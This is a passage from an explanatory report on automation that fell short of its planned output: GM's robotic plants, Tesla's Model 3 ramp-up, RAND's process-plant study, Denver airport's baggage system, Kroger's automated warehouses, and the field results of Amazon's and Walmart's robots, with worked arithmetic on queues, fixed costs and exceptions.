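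*Modeling an AGV Automobile Body-Framing System* had given a more hopeful picture of a similar idea. It simulated the guided vehicles and robots that GM's Canadian company was planning for its plant in Oshawa, Ontario. The simulated system met its target, and its output hardly changed when the modellers varied the failure rates of three critical processes. It could also make 20% more cars per shift, but only with 70% more guided vehicles. Simulations like this help planners decide how many vehicles to buy, but they are a weaker guide to untried equipment because they include only the kinds of failure that the modellers thought of, and few would have thought to include a computer that sends the wrong body parts.

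GM did have a test facility for making axles with robots, the Vanguard plant in Saginaw, Michigan, which had 42 hourly workers on two shifts and none on the third. In tests in 1987, it switched from one axle design to another in under ten minutes. But Weber reports that it never reached its goal of running without people, and that GM closed it in 1992 after passing some of its techniques to other plants. Vanguard started up in the autumn of 1986, a year after Hamtramck had opened, so its lessons came too late for that showcase plant.

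### How much General Motors spent

Published totals for GM's automation programme range from $40 billion to $90 billion, mostly because they cover different periods and include spending on things other than automation. Weber gives $40 billion for a capital spending programme in the 1980s. The University of Texas account gives $42 billion for re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones between 1980 and 1987.

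The best evidence of GM's spending is a 1986 statement by its finance chief, F. Alan Smith, quoted by the Tuck School of Business. Smith said that GM had spent $45 billion on its car business since 1980 and planned to spend another $34.7 billion from 1986 through 1989, for a total of almost $80 billion. Myatt (1987), in *Inside the New Automation*, quotes an April 1986 newspaper report that GM would spend nearly $80 billion by the end of the decade on research, technology, tooling and new products. Myatt took this to be on top of what GM had already spent, but Smith's figures suggest that it was the total for the decade.

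Lean Blog gives $90 billion over ten years, and Civic Media (2026) repeats the figure as the cost of robots and other automation in new assembly plants. That can't be right if the finance chief's numbers are correct. A car company's capital budget also pays for buildings and for the tools and dies that each new model needs. Seven new plants at Hamtramck's price would have cost $3.5 billion, less than a tenth of the $42 billion. GM evidently spent tens of billions of dollars on modernising its car business, but the share spent on automation and the return on it are unknown.

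### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla repeated part of this experience thirty years later. In August 2017, as it began making the Model 3, its first mass-market car, it told investors that it expected to make just over 1,500 in the third quarter and to reach a rate of 5,000 a week by the end of the year. It made 260 in the quarter. In its October production statement, Tesla said that the vast majority of its manufacturing subsystems could run at a high rate, but a handful had taken longer than expected to start up, which is enough to hold back the output of an entire linked line.

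| Final week of | Tesla's target for weekly output, and when it set it | Cars made |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 5,000 (August 2017) | 793, in seven working days |
| March 2018 | 5,000 (November 2017), cut to 2,500 (January 2018) | 2,020 |
| June 2018 | 5,000 (January 2018) | 5,031 |

In December 2017, Tesla fell 84% short of its original target. In its shareholder letter that November, it had named the automated battery-module assembly line in Nevada as the main bottleneck. Tesla had to take over and redesign the first two of the line's four zones, where outside suppliers had done much of the work, and everything after those zones had to wait for them.

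Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week partly by automating less. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in April 2018 that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake". He also said in a television interview that the company had torn out a complex network of conveyors because it didn't work. In May, Tesla told shareholders that it had temporarily replaced some automated processes with manual or partly manual ones. In June it added an assembly line in a large tent outside the factory.

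The 5,031 cars also came from an all-out push in a single week. Tesla made 53,239 Model 3s in the following quarter, or about 4,050 a week, so its sustained output was about a fifth below that week's rate. Tesla added people, rebuilt equipment and opened another line in the same few months, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the recovery came from removing automation.

### Forty-three process plants

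It is easy to blame untested machines for famous failures like those at GM and Tesla. Testing that explanation requires a larger group of plants, including some that worked. Merrow and colleagues assembled one at RAND for the study that also supplied the usual planning assumption of 85 to 95% of design capacity. These were chemical, oil and mineral plants, so the numbers below should not be applied to a car factory. But as on an assembly line, material passes through a series of linked steps, and the failure of one piece of equipment can shut down part or all of the plant.

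Thirty-four companies supplied data on plants that they had built in the United States and Canada over the previous fifteen years. For 43 of the plants the researchers had monthly output as a percentage of design capacity. They asked separately about periods when weak demand or a lack of raw material had held a plant back, so that they could concentrate on technical causes. They also ignored the first six months after start-up, when teething trouble is normal. (In the first three months the plants averaged only about 40%.)

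In months 7 to 12, average output was 72% of design capacity, while planners usually assumed 85% to 95%. Twenty-two of the 43 plants fell short of 85%. The standard deviation was 30 percentage points, and about a quarter of the plants produced half their design capacity or less. Many of these never recovered, and their owners permanently lowered the official capacity.

A shortfall of this size can ruin an investment. Merrow and colleagues calculated the price per barrel that a $1.6 billion plant making oil from shale would need to earn a 15% return. The price was under $40 if the plant ran at 85% of design capacity, and over $60 if it ran at 50%. If the plant ran at 30% for its first three years and at 90% for the next seventeen, the price was still over $50, because early income is worth more than late income.

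### An equation for a new plant's output

The researchers then looked for features that a planner could know before construction and that would predict output. Four of them together accounted for about 90% of the variation between plants:

output in months 7 to 12 (% of design capacity) = 85.77 − 9.69 × new steps + 0.33 × percentage of balance equations known from earlier plants − 4.12 × waste difficulty − 17.91 if the plant processes solids

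A step is a part of the plant that carries out one chemical or physical change. It counts as new if it includes technology that nobody has used commercially before. Each new step lowers predicted output by almost ten points.

The balance equations describe how much material and energy flows into and out of each step. Engineers need them to choose the size of every vessel, pump and pipe. They can take the numbers from the records of an earlier plant that ran the same process, but if there isn't one, they have to calculate them from theory. Merrow and colleagues were surprised by how much the source of the numbers mattered, even after they had accounted for how many steps were new. They suspected this reflected where in the plant the new steps were. If the first of ten steps is new, engineers have to guess what will come out of it, and therefore how large to make everything downstream, whereas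 if only the last is new, they know almost everything about the flows that reach it.

Waste difficulty is a rating from 0 to 5 by the company's own engineers of how much trouble they had developing a way to handle the plant's waste. The last term applies to plants whose main raw material or product is solid. The 15 solids plants averaged only 49% of design capacity, compared with 84% for the 28 that handled liquids or gases. The solids term itself accounts for about half of that gap. Most of the rest arises because engineers knew only 26% of the balance equations for solids plants from earlier plants, compared with 69% for the others. The researchers strongly suspected that theory and instruments were much cruder for solids, which can clog and wear away equipment, than for fluids.

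Take a plant that processes solids and has three new steps, half of its balance equations known and a waste difficulty of 2.

| Term | Average of the 43 plants | Example plant | Contribution to the example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | +85.77 |
| New steps | 1.72 | 3 | −29.07 |
| Balance equations known | 54% | 50% | +16.50 |
| Waste difficulty | 2.0 | 2 | −8.24 |
| Processes solids | 35% of plants | Yes | −17.91 |
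| Predicted output | 72% | | 47% |

A sponsor who had promised the board 90% for this plant should expect to miss by 43 points. With no new steps, the plant's predicted output would be 76%. The equation's typical error was about nine points, so it can't be used to distinguish a plant that will reach 47% from one that will reach 52%, but it can be used to distinguish both from a plant that will reach 90%.

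### Why complexity did not matter

The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of design capacity, and the other 34 averaged 66%. The total number of steps was weakly linked to poor output on its own, but it explained nothing more once the researchers had accounted for the number of new steps. The number of places where the builders had joined proven steps in a new combination also explained nothing more. This surprised the researchers, who had expected new combinations to cause at least some trouble at start-up.

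The arithmetic of linked stations suggests a reason. In an invented example, a plant has 17 proven steps, each available 99.8% of the time, and three new ones, each available 85% of the time. The whole plant is available 59% of the time. Adding ten more proven steps lowers that to 58%, while adding one more new step lowers it to 50%. A long line loses much of its availability when every step is slightly unreliable, as in the line of 20 stations at 98%. But when decades of use have made most steps almost perfect, most of the loss comes from the few new ones.

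This also explains why the number of new steps predicted output better than the share of steps that were new. Three unreliable steps reduce output as much in a line of ten steps as in a line of thirty. The share of the budget spent on new technology predicted output even less well, since a cheap new step can stop a plant as completely as an expensive one. Large plants did no worse than small ones.

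The result doesn't prove that new combinations are safe, because a study of 43 plants can easily miss a moderate effect. Plants with more new combinations did have slightly lower output before the researchers allowed for the other factors. Chemical engineers also join their steps with pipes, where they can measure temperature, pressure and flow, whereas GM had to get machines from different makers to exchange data using a standard that was still unfinished. The connection between two proven machines in a 1980s car plant could therefore be a new step itself.

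The study also found that companies often introduced several new steps in one plant when they could have tried them one at a time, because they wanted the best available technology throughout. Plants that ended up below 40% of design capacity typically had four or more new steps and few balance equations known from earlier plants. A successful pilot plant did not make a new step proven. Only commercial use did, so the researchers advised that a demonstration plant should at least use equipment as large as the commercial plant's.

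### How far to trust the equation

Merrow and colleagues checked the equation against the same 43 plants they had used to create it. Its predictions were within ten points of actual output for 32 plants and within 20 points for 42. But they had collected some 400 facts about each plant and tried many of them before settling on four, which makes a close fit by luck more likely. By the standard applied to the sepsis model, the equation still needed external validation.

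The waste rating may also be biased by hindsight. Engineers gave it after their plants had been running and they knew the results, so those whose plants had failed may have remembered development as harder than it was. This resembles the label leakage in the sepsis data. Merrow and colleagues found that engineers who rated projects still in development rarely differed by more than one point, which corresponds to about four points of output. That shows the ratings are consistent, but it doesn't rule out hindsight in the original 43.

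The companies volunteered and had the final say over which plants to include. RAND had asked them for plants with more new technology than usual, and had asked them not to pick any plant solely because it had missed its forecast. The 72% average therefore comes from mostly innovative plants and is probably too low for process plants in general. It could also be too high for innovative plants, if companies preferred not to discuss their worst failures.

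The equation also adds and subtracts fixed amounts, so it gives unrealistic answers at the extremes. For a plant with no new steps, all balance equations known, no waste difficulty and no solids, it predicts 119% of design capacity. Plants occasionally exceed design capacity, but usually by less. For a solids plant with six new steps, no known equations and the worst waste rating, it predicts minus 11%. The researchers tried curved versions, which did no better within the range of their data. They trusted the direction of each effect more than its exact size, and advised companies to refit the equation using records from their own plants.

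## Capacity that real demand could not use: airport baggage and grocery warehouses

The RAND study of process plants concentrated on technical faults, but even sound equipment disappoints if work arrives faster than it can handle, or if too little arrives to cover its cost. Denver's new airport had the first problem in the 1990s, along with several others, and the American grocer Kroger had the second in the 2020s.

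### Denver's baggage carts

The farthest concourse of Denver's new airport was about a mile from the terminal. *New Denver Airport* (1994), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that planners wanted something much faster than the usual tractors pulling luggage carts. They ordered an automated system from BAE Automated Systems, a Texas company, for about $195 million. Its 4,000 small carts ran on 17 miles of track at up to 24 miles an hour, controlled by more than 150 computers. BAE designed the system to get a bag from check-in to the aircraft within 20 minutes.

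Richard de Neufville, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied Denver airport's baggage system before the airport opened. In *The baggage system at Denver* (1994), he argued that a new and complex system is unlikely to perform acceptably near its capacity. At Denver, the main reason was how bags got onto the carts.

Bags flow continuously on an ordinary conveyor, but at Denver each bag needed its own cart, and the computers sent the bag's destination by radio to a tag on that cart. A belt brought the bags to a loading point beside the track. As de Neufville explained, the belt could move forward only when an empty cart was there to take the first bag. If none came, the belt stopped and every bag behind had to wait, even if all the motors were working and the track was clear.

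The claimed rate was about one bag a second on each line. De Neufville gives 60 bags a minute, and GAO's 1994 report gives up to 70. GAO's *Denver International Airport* (1995) gives the specification as 65.

### Sharing out the empty carts

A line can keep up its rated speed only if enough carts are circulating to serve it:

carts needed = bags loaded per minute × minutes per round trip

If a cart's round trip takes ten minutes, a line running at 65 bags a minute needs 650 carts, so 4,000 carts can keep only six lines at full speed. The ten minutes is an assumption, and some round trips would have taken longer, because the installers had planned on up to ten minutes for a one-way trip.

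Calleam Consulting's *Case Study* (2008) reports more than 100 check-in rows and arrival gates where bags entered the system. Most would be quiet at any moment, but the computers had to have empty carts waiting at whichever became busy. When a full aircraft landed, its gate suddenly needed hundreds of carts, and sending them there left fewer for the check-in desks.

Engineers call this problem line balancing, a term that in car plants means dividing assembly work among the stations. *A model predictive control approach for the line balancing in baggage handling* (Zeinaly, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) defines it as assigning a limited number of empty carts to the loading stations. This is hard because a cart takes minutes to arrive, so the software has to send it before the bags appear. The researchers' software looks ahead over a short period, calculates how many carts to send to each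 station, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. The exact calculation was too slow for many stations, so they simplified it. They demonstrated the method on a simulated layout with two loading stations. Denver's engineers had tried to serve more than 100 stations 18 years earlier.

*Simulating the Denver Airport Automated Baggage System* (Swartz, 1997) modelled one concourse with 2,000 carts, which all started at the terminal and never jammed or went astray. Carts carried bags from check-in out to the gates, and each landing aircraft needed another 200 carts. After about an hour and a half of simulated time, so few carts remained at the terminal that one more landing would probably have brought the system to a halt.

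The model was crude. Swartz admitted that starting every cart at the terminal was a bad choice, and the program printed with the article uses 3,000 carts and sends 400 to each aircraft, which doesn't match the article's description. So we can't use its numbers to determine when Denver's carts would have run out. But the model shows that one part of an airport can run short of carts while other carts stand at the gates.

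### Why average load is a poor guide

Queues also get much longer as a system approaches its capacity. In the simplest queueing model, items arrive at random at a single server, which takes a varying time over each. The server could be a loading point, a clerk or a machine. Utilisation, u, is the rate at which work arrives divided by the fastest rate at which the server can handle it. On average:

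number waiting = u² ÷ (1 − u)

| Utilisation | Average number waiting | Average wait, as a multiple of the time to handle one item |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 4 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 9 |
| 95% | 18 | 19 |
| 99% | 98 | 99 |

Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% adds less than a fifth to the load but makes the queue more than five times as long. A server can't save up its idle time, so when a burst comes it can clear it only with whatever spare capacity it has left. A machine that takes exactly the same time over every item has a queue half as long, but the queue still grows steeply as utilisation approaches 100%.

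At one bag a second, a queue of 18 bags means a wait of less than 20 seconds, which no passenger would notice. But Denver had well over a hundred queues that fed into each other, so a delay in one changed what arrived at the next. The formula also holds only if the average load stays constant and below capacity. An airport's load sometimes exceeds capacity, and it varies with the season, the time of day, the type of aircraft at each gate and how many passengers have brought skis. De Neufville thought there might be over a thousand realistic load patterns, and the software had to handle all of them.

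In an invented example, a loading point can handle 60 bags a minute and receives an average of 48 a minute over an hour, which is 80% utilisation. The bags arrive unevenly, at 72 a minute for the first 20 minutes and 36 a minute for the remaining 40. During the rush, the queue grows by 12 bags a minute and reaches 240, so the last bag to arrive in the rush waits four minutes, a delay the airport could tolerate.

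If busy gates elsewhere take so many carts that only 30 a minute reach this loading point, the queue grows by 42 bags a minute and reaches 840 by the end of the rush. The last bag then waits 28 minutes for a cart, which alone breaks the 20-minute promise. The queue keeps growing after the rush because 36 bags still arrive each minute, but only 30 carts do.

An airport can protect itself with spare capacity or a second way of moving bags. Denver's original design had no useful backup. De Neufville reports that the planners had provided neither enough tractors and carts nor access roads between check-in and the aircraft.

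### From three concourses to one

In August 1990 the consultants Breier Neidle Patrone told Denver that an airport-wide automated system could not be ready for the planned opening in October 1993. Westword's *CRASH AND CARRY* reports that they had also studied a version in which each cart carried a batch of bags, which would have needed far fewer trips. The city chose tractors and carts instead. A year later it reversed that decision because its aviation director wanted one system for the whole airport and baggage experts from United and American Airlines had assured him there was time.

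BAE also built a large prototype in a warehouse, which Calleam Consulting says reportedly convinced the airport's chief engineer. A prototype can show that carts load bags and follow the track, but not whether thousands of carts will be in the right places when several flights land together.

The first large-scale test, in February 1994, produced major failures. GAO's 1994 report describes some of the faults found in testing. At one spot, the system kept unloading bags onto a jammed belt because its electronic eye couldn't detect the pile. After another jam, the computers no longer had a correct record of which carts were full and loaded more bags into them. Bags then fell onto the track and caused more jams. By the autumn, BAE still had 72 tasks to finish before the system was ready for testing, including extra track and new software for what it called "empty car management".

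The city postponed the opening four times. GAO estimated in 1994 that the delay would cost the airport and the airlines about $360 million, including $86 million for modifying the system and building a conventional one beside it.

| | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Airport opening | October 1993 | February 1995 |
| Automated concourses | Three | One |
| Bags carried | Departing, arriving and transferring, for all airlines | Departing, for United |
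| Bags per minute on each line | 65 | 30 (revised specification) |
| Cost of baggage handling | About $195 million | Over $290 million |

The final cost seems to include the conventional system, then estimated at $63 million, because the changes GAO lists don't add up to $290 million without it. The drop from 65 bags a minute to 30 is 54%, but 30 is the rate the new contract required. Without a measured rate from daily use, we can't tell whether the actual shortfall in speed was larger or smaller.

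In 1995 the city still hoped to extend the automation to a second concourse, but it never did. The New York Times' *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (2005) reports that no airline except United ever used the system and that it never worked for arriving flights. United gave it up in 2005, expecting to save $1 million a month in maintenance, and said that its baggage handlers made fewer mistakes than the computer.

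The promised gain in speed may have been small. The city estimated that tractors and carts would take 20 to 25 minutes, compared with 20 for the automated system. The airlines thought the estimate for tractors and carts was far too optimistic. United expected up to 50 minutes for its most remote gates and said it would need 600 baggage workers on top of the 1,100 it had at the old airport. Both sides had a stake in their estimates, since the city wanted to open the airport and United wanted its automated system.

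### How much of Denver's failure was due to load

De Neufville's argument about queues is persuasive, but Denver didn't fully test it, because mechanical and software faults stopped the system before it could carry a full day's bags for the whole airport. BAE also had less than two years to build the system. Calleam Consulting describes it as ten times larger than any earlier automated baggage system, so it had the same trouble with untried equipment as the car plants and process plants.

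The repairs are better evidence that load mattered. BAE, the city and United rerouted the carts so that more of them served United's concourse, simplified the software that managed them, and more than halved the rate on each line. Each of these changes makes it easier to supply a loading point with empty carts. But slower carts also spill fewer bags and collide less violently, so we can't attribute the lower rate to a shortage of carts alone.

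Automated baggage handling could work at the time, as Munich's airport showed. According to Westword, its system had run correctly since May 1992, though it was smaller and simpler than Denver's and much slower than Denver's was meant to be. Munich also tested for longer than Denver. Round-the-clock testing of the complete system began two years before the airport opened, according to Westword, or six months before, according to Calleam Consulting. With even six months of such testing, Denver's engineers would have found the faults they met in 1994 early enough to build a backup.

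### Kroger's grocery warehouses

Kroger, the largest grocer in the United States, had the opposite problem. In 2018 it agreed with Ocado, a British grocery technology company, to build automated warehouses for online orders. Kroger originally committed to 20 sites, according to Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*.

Kroger opened eight of the 20 warehouses it had planned. Grocery Dive reports that the first began work in Monroe, Ohio, in 2021, and that others followed quickly until late 2023, when Kroger paused to see whether the finished sites met its performance standards. In March 2024 it closed three smaller depots that relayed orders from the main warehouses. In November 2025 it announced that it would close the warehouses in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida the following January. Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses*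 adds that Kroger cancelled a planned site in Charlotte, North Carolina, but kept its plan for one in Phoenix. The closures left five warehouses open, a quarter of the number planned.

Kroger took a $2.6 billion charge against its earnings. Ryan, writing for the trade site RetailWire, reports that this covered both the closures and the network's "not meeting financial expectations". Much of such a charge usually reflects money already spent on assets that are now worth less. Kroger also agreed to pay Ocado $350 million, about seven times the roughly $50 million in fee revenue that, according to Chain Store Age, Ocado expected to lose from the closures in its 2026 financial year.

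Across the whole network, Kroger never opened 12 planned sites and closed three others. These counts show how far Kroger retreated from its plan, but judging how well the machines worked would require each site's planned and actual orders.

### The same fixed cost over fewer orders

An automated warehouse has to pay for its building, robots and software however many orders it fills. In an invented example, these fixed costs come to $50 million a year:

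fixed cost per order = yearly fixed cost ÷ orders per year

The fixed cost is $10 an order with 5 million orders a year and $20 with half as many. Suppose the robots save $12 in wages on each order, compared with paying staff to collect the groceries from a shop's shelves. The warehouse then needs about 4.2 million orders a year to break even ($50 million ÷ $12).

| Orders a year | Wages saved | Fixed cost | Gain or loss |
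|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $60 million | $50 million | +$10 million |
| 4.2 million | $50 million | $50 million | 0 |
| 2.5 million | $30 million | $50 million | −$20 million |

If orders fall by one sixth, the gain disappears, even if every robot works as the seller promised. A grocer that fills online orders from its existing shops is less exposed to such a fall, because the shops also serve other customers and it mostly pays for the staff time each online order takes.

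Delivery adds to the problem. If a van and its driver cost $400 a day (another invented figure), each delivery costs $20 when the driver makes 20 a day and $40 when the driver makes ten. Drivers can make more deliveries when customers live close together, so a busy warehouse can still lose money if its customers are spread over a wide area.

Kroger's decisions fit this arithmetic. According to Supply Chain Dive, the company said it would keep using the automated sites in markets where demand is denser, while filling more orders from its shops and expanding its work with outside delivery companies. It expected the changes to add about $400 million to its online profits in 2026, though this too is a sponsor's forecast.

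One possible reason for the shortage of orders is that shoppers went back to shops quickly after the pandemic, as an analyst at the research firm eMarketer told The Spokesman-Review. That may explain why Kroger built so fast from 2021 and then stopped, but it can't explain the original plan for 20 sites, which Kroger made in 2018, before the pandemic.

Another possibility is that customers wanted faster delivery. Kroger's chief executive, Ron Sargent, gave this as one aim of the changes in a statement quoted by Newsday. A central warehouse is usually farther from a customer than the nearest shop, so it is badly placed to deliver within an hour. warehouseautomation.ca's *Kroger and Ocado*, a trade blog post, also questions whether this type of warehouse suits same-day grocery delivery. If speed was the problem, people may have been ordering plenty of groceries online but wanting them sooner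 than the warehouses could cheaply deliver them.

Ocado was more hopeful, saying that the five remaining sites, in Ohio, Texas, Georgia, Colorado and Michigan, would carry on and that Kroger had ordered more capacity for the Detroit site to use in 2026. Retailers elsewhere kept buying. In August 2026 Ocado and the retailer Lotte opened their first automated warehouse in South Korea (Peachey, 2026, *Ocado and Lotte launch automated fulfilment centre in South Korea*). In the same month, ISN Magazine's *Ocado and nemlig* (2026) described the Danish online grocer nemlig as Ocado's latest European partner. These deals show that other grocers expect the system to pay, as Kroger did in 2018. Whether it does pay in densely populated markets depends on orders and costs per site, which can't be inferred from an opening or a new contract.

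### Telling a slow machine from an idle one

A warehouse that can't reach its rated speed and one that gets too few orders can look the same in a company's accounts. For example, two hypothetical warehouses might each be built to fill 5 million orders a year at a fixed cost of $50 million.

| | Slow warehouse | Underused warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that customers want to place | 5 million | 2.5 million |
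| Orders that the machines can fill | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Orders filled | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Fixed cost per order | $20 | $20 |
| What a visitor would see | Late orders and a backlog | Robots standing still |
| Possible remedy | Repairs or a redesign | More customers or a smaller site |

To tell them apart, the owner has to record output only while orders are waiting. During those hours, the slow warehouse falls far below its rated speed. The underused one reaches its rated speed but has no orders for much of the day. Faster robots would not help the underused warehouse, and a discount that attracted more customers would worsen the slow one's backlog.

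A yearly or daily average can also hide both faults at one site. A warehouse might fall behind on Friday evenings and have almost no work on Tuesday mornings. More robots would help on Fridays but raise the fixed cost for the whole week. Delivery slots can move some Friday orders to quieter days, if customers will accept them. An airport has less freedom to move work, because a bag has to leave on its passenger's flight.

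The extra capacity for Detroit suggests that low demand hurt Kroger more than the robots' performance did, since a company is unlikely to expand a site where the machines can't do the work. This is weak evidence, because the expansion may have been part of the settlement with Ocado, and one good site doesn't show that the machines worked equally well at the three that closed.

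## Cases the demonstration left out: robots that pick, carry and sort

Kroger's robots fell short because they had too few orders. Robots with enough work can also fall short, because real sites have objects and mishaps that the maker left out of the demonstration.

A robot's maker can choose the objects for a demonstration, keep the lighting constant and have someone put everything back in place after each attempt. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed what robots could do without human control and found that many demonstrations seemed to depend on controlled set-ups, a narrow range of objects and a lot of resetting. In one demonstration, a robot positioned the planks of a simple IKEA shelf, but a person put in all the screws and the last plank had purpose-built handles.

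A warehouse is much more varied than a demonstration. One Amazon building can hold more than a million different products, and new ones keep arriving. Parcels lie in piles, some almost buried, and plastic bags fold in ways that boxes don't. The robots' suction cups wear out. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, wrote in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is coping with new settings and objects, rather than agility or dexterity.

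### What exceptions cost

An exception is an item or event that the automation can't handle and a person must resolve. Suppose a robot is rated at 600 picks an hour, or one every six seconds, but on 2% of picks it stops for 60 seconds until someone clears the fault. A hundred picks then take 600 seconds of work and 120 seconds of waiting, so the robot delivers 500 an hour. In general:

picks per hour = 3,600 ÷ (seconds per pick + share of exceptions × seconds per stop)

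| Share of picks that stop the robot | Picks an hour if each stop lasts 60 seconds | Picks an hour if each stop lasts 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 594 | 571 |
| 1% | 545 | 400 |
| 2% | 500 | 300 |
| 5% | 400 | 171 |

A robot that attempts a pick every six seconds and succeeds 98% of the time loses a sixth of its rated output if it waits one minute for help after each failure, and half if it waits five. A two-minute video probably won't show this, because it covers only 20 picks and there is a two-in-three chance that all of them succeed (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

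Exceptions also take up staff time. At a 2% exception rate, the robot stops ten times an hour and needs a total of ten minutes of someone's attention. One person could in theory look after six such robots, but only if no two stopped at once. In practice, stopped robots would wait for the attendant, as bags waited for carts in Denver, and each stop would last longer than 60 seconds.

### Amazon's stowing robot

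Makers rarely publish enough field data to apply this arithmetic, but Amazon has done so for a robot that stows goods on storage shelves. Workers do this job by hand more than 14 billion times a year. The shelves are fabric bookcases divided into bins, with elastic bands across the front to hold items in. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that pulls the bands aside with one arm and inserts the item with another. If a bin is too full, the second arm first pushes the contents aside with a thin metal plank.

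The system had made over 500,000 stows in a working warehouse. Human observers checked the outcome of the latest 100,000 attempts.

| Outcome | All attempts | Item placed in free space | Other items pushed aside first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item not stored but still in the gripper | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Item dropped, damaged or badly placed | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

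About a fifth of the attempts involved pushing other items aside, and these attempts produced 40% of the dropped, damaged or badly placed items. The causes were often specific to one object. A clear plastic pack, half hidden behind the lip of a bin, jammed the items around it. A bagged soft toy caught on the edge of a bin, bent and slid out. A book's pages folded back against the item next to it.

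When the item stays in the gripper, the robot sends it back to wait for another bin, which takes time but doesn't need a person. Someone has to pick up any item that falls on the floor, and at the published rates, each robot dropped about ten items an hour.

Some of those drops resulted from a choice to favor speed. On 4.8% of stows, the arm failed to clear the elastic bands completely, but the robot continued anyway. Finishing the attempt took only one to four seconds, and 60% of such attempts succeeded. This makes sense if the aim is to store as many items as possible per hour, but it leaves staff with more fallen goods to deal with. Hudson and colleagues say this must change as Amazon expands the system.

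Amazon designed the robots to stow 80% of the warehouse's items at 300 an hour. In March 2025 they averaged 224 an hour, 25% below that target but only 8% below the 243 that people on the same floor averaged.

The paper's cycle times suggest that failed attempts caused most of the shortfall. If every attempt had succeeded, the robots would have stored about 295 items an hour, allowing six seconds to change shelves after every eight items. Including the failures in the table lowers that to about 240. These estimates are rough because the March average and the 100,000 attempts may not cover the same period. In a separate test at a single workstation, a robot using the same method of matching items to bins stored 308 items an hour. The robot could therefore meet its design rate in one place, though the average across the robots was much lower.

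None of these rates includes the work of the one person who feeds three robots, checks each item and keeps out unsuitable ones such as liquids. Together the three robots store about 670 items an hour, nearly three times as many as one person stowing by hand. But the saving is smaller once the owner counts the staff who pick up fallen items and repair machines. Hudson and colleagues estimate that people would also stow 4.5% faster, and no longer need stepladders, if robots filled only the top shelves.

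Amazon also recreated some conditions of a demonstration inside the warehouse. It installed bright lighting panels in front of the shelves, and a person screens the items before they reach the robot one at a time. Factory and warehouse owners can often narrow a task permanently in this way, but a comparison with manual work should include the cost.

At the first Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest for research teams, the best robot picked about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate, while a person could pick about 400 an hour on a harder version of the task, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016). Robots have improved greatly in the ten years since.

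### One fleet of parcel robots, two success rates

Amazon has far more experience with Robin, an arm with suction cups that lifts parcels from a pile on a conveyor and puts each on a small mobile robot. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, report a success rate of 98% over more than 200 million picks. But when they compared six ways of choosing where to grip, with about 1.16 million picks each on the same fleet, the best succeeded on 93.7% of picks and the worst on 90.6%.

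The paper doesn't explain the difference, but later data suggest a reason. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, tested similar arms in workcells built to resemble the warehouse. With the existing method, the arm failed to deliver the parcel on 2.2% of picks. On another 4.5% the software found no grip that the arm could reach without a collision, and on 0.8% the arm picked up several parcels together. Counting only the first kind of failure gives a success rate of 98%, and counting all three gives 92%. If Amazon defined success differently for the two figures in the 2023 paper, both could be right.

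The choice of definition matters because the robots were handling up to 6 million parcels a day by 2023, according to the same team's *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023). At that volume, a 2% failure rate means 120,000 failed parcels a day, and a 7% rate means 420,000. The arm tries again if a parcel stays on the belt, so only those that fall off or block the machine become exceptions, which need a person. To plan staffing, a buyer needs the number of human interventions per hour, which neither success rate provides.

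Different definitions of failure may also explain why Rivière and Denain, relying on interviews with roboticists, put reliability in commercial warehouse picking above 99%. The stowing robot succeeded 86% of the time by the strictest count, and 95% of the time if only dropped, damaged or badly placed items count as failures.

### Walmart's shelf scanners

A company can also drop a robot because the alternative has become cheaper. In 2017 Walmart began putting robots in more than 50 shops to photograph the shelves and spot missing or misplaced goods and wrong prices. Its technology chief, Jeremy King, said in Reuters' *Walmart Is Putting Shelf-Scanning Robots in Over 50 U.S. Stores* (2017) that the robots were 50% more productive than people, three times faster and significantly more accurate. Staff had time to check the shelves only about twice a week.

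The robots, made by Bossa Nova Robotics, eventually worked in about 500 shops. Walmart had announced plans for 1,000, according to The Robot Report. It ended the contract in November 2020. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that workers could get similar results and that there was some concern about how shoppers reacted to the robots, according to CBS News' *Walmart laying off shelf-scanning robots to let humans do the work*. By then, more staff were walking the aisles to collect online orders, which produced new data on missing stock, according to Retail TouchPoints' *WSJ* (2020).

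Walmart seems to have published no field results to compare with King's figures, so the shortfall is unknown. Bossa Nova's chief executive, Sarjoun Skaff, told Fierce Electronics that the company's robots had "excelled" in the shops. Even if he is right, Walmart may have been right to stop using them. King had compared the robots with staff who made a special trip to scan the shelves. By 2020 Walmart had workers in the aisles anyway, and having them check the shelves cost little extra, so even a robot three times as fast would have saved little. Staff also still had to restock the shelves after the robot had found a gap.

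Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of several arms for sorting and moving parcels, in October 2025 and halted it within six months. According to TechBriefly's *Amazon shuts down Blue Jay warehouse robotics project after six months* (2026), a spokesman then described it as a prototype, which the launch material had not made clear. TechSpot attributes the halt to significant engineering challenges. Amazon had developed Blue Jay in about a year and was testing it at one site in South Carolina, so it is closer to a failed trial than to a failed deployment.

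### Humanoid robots in factories

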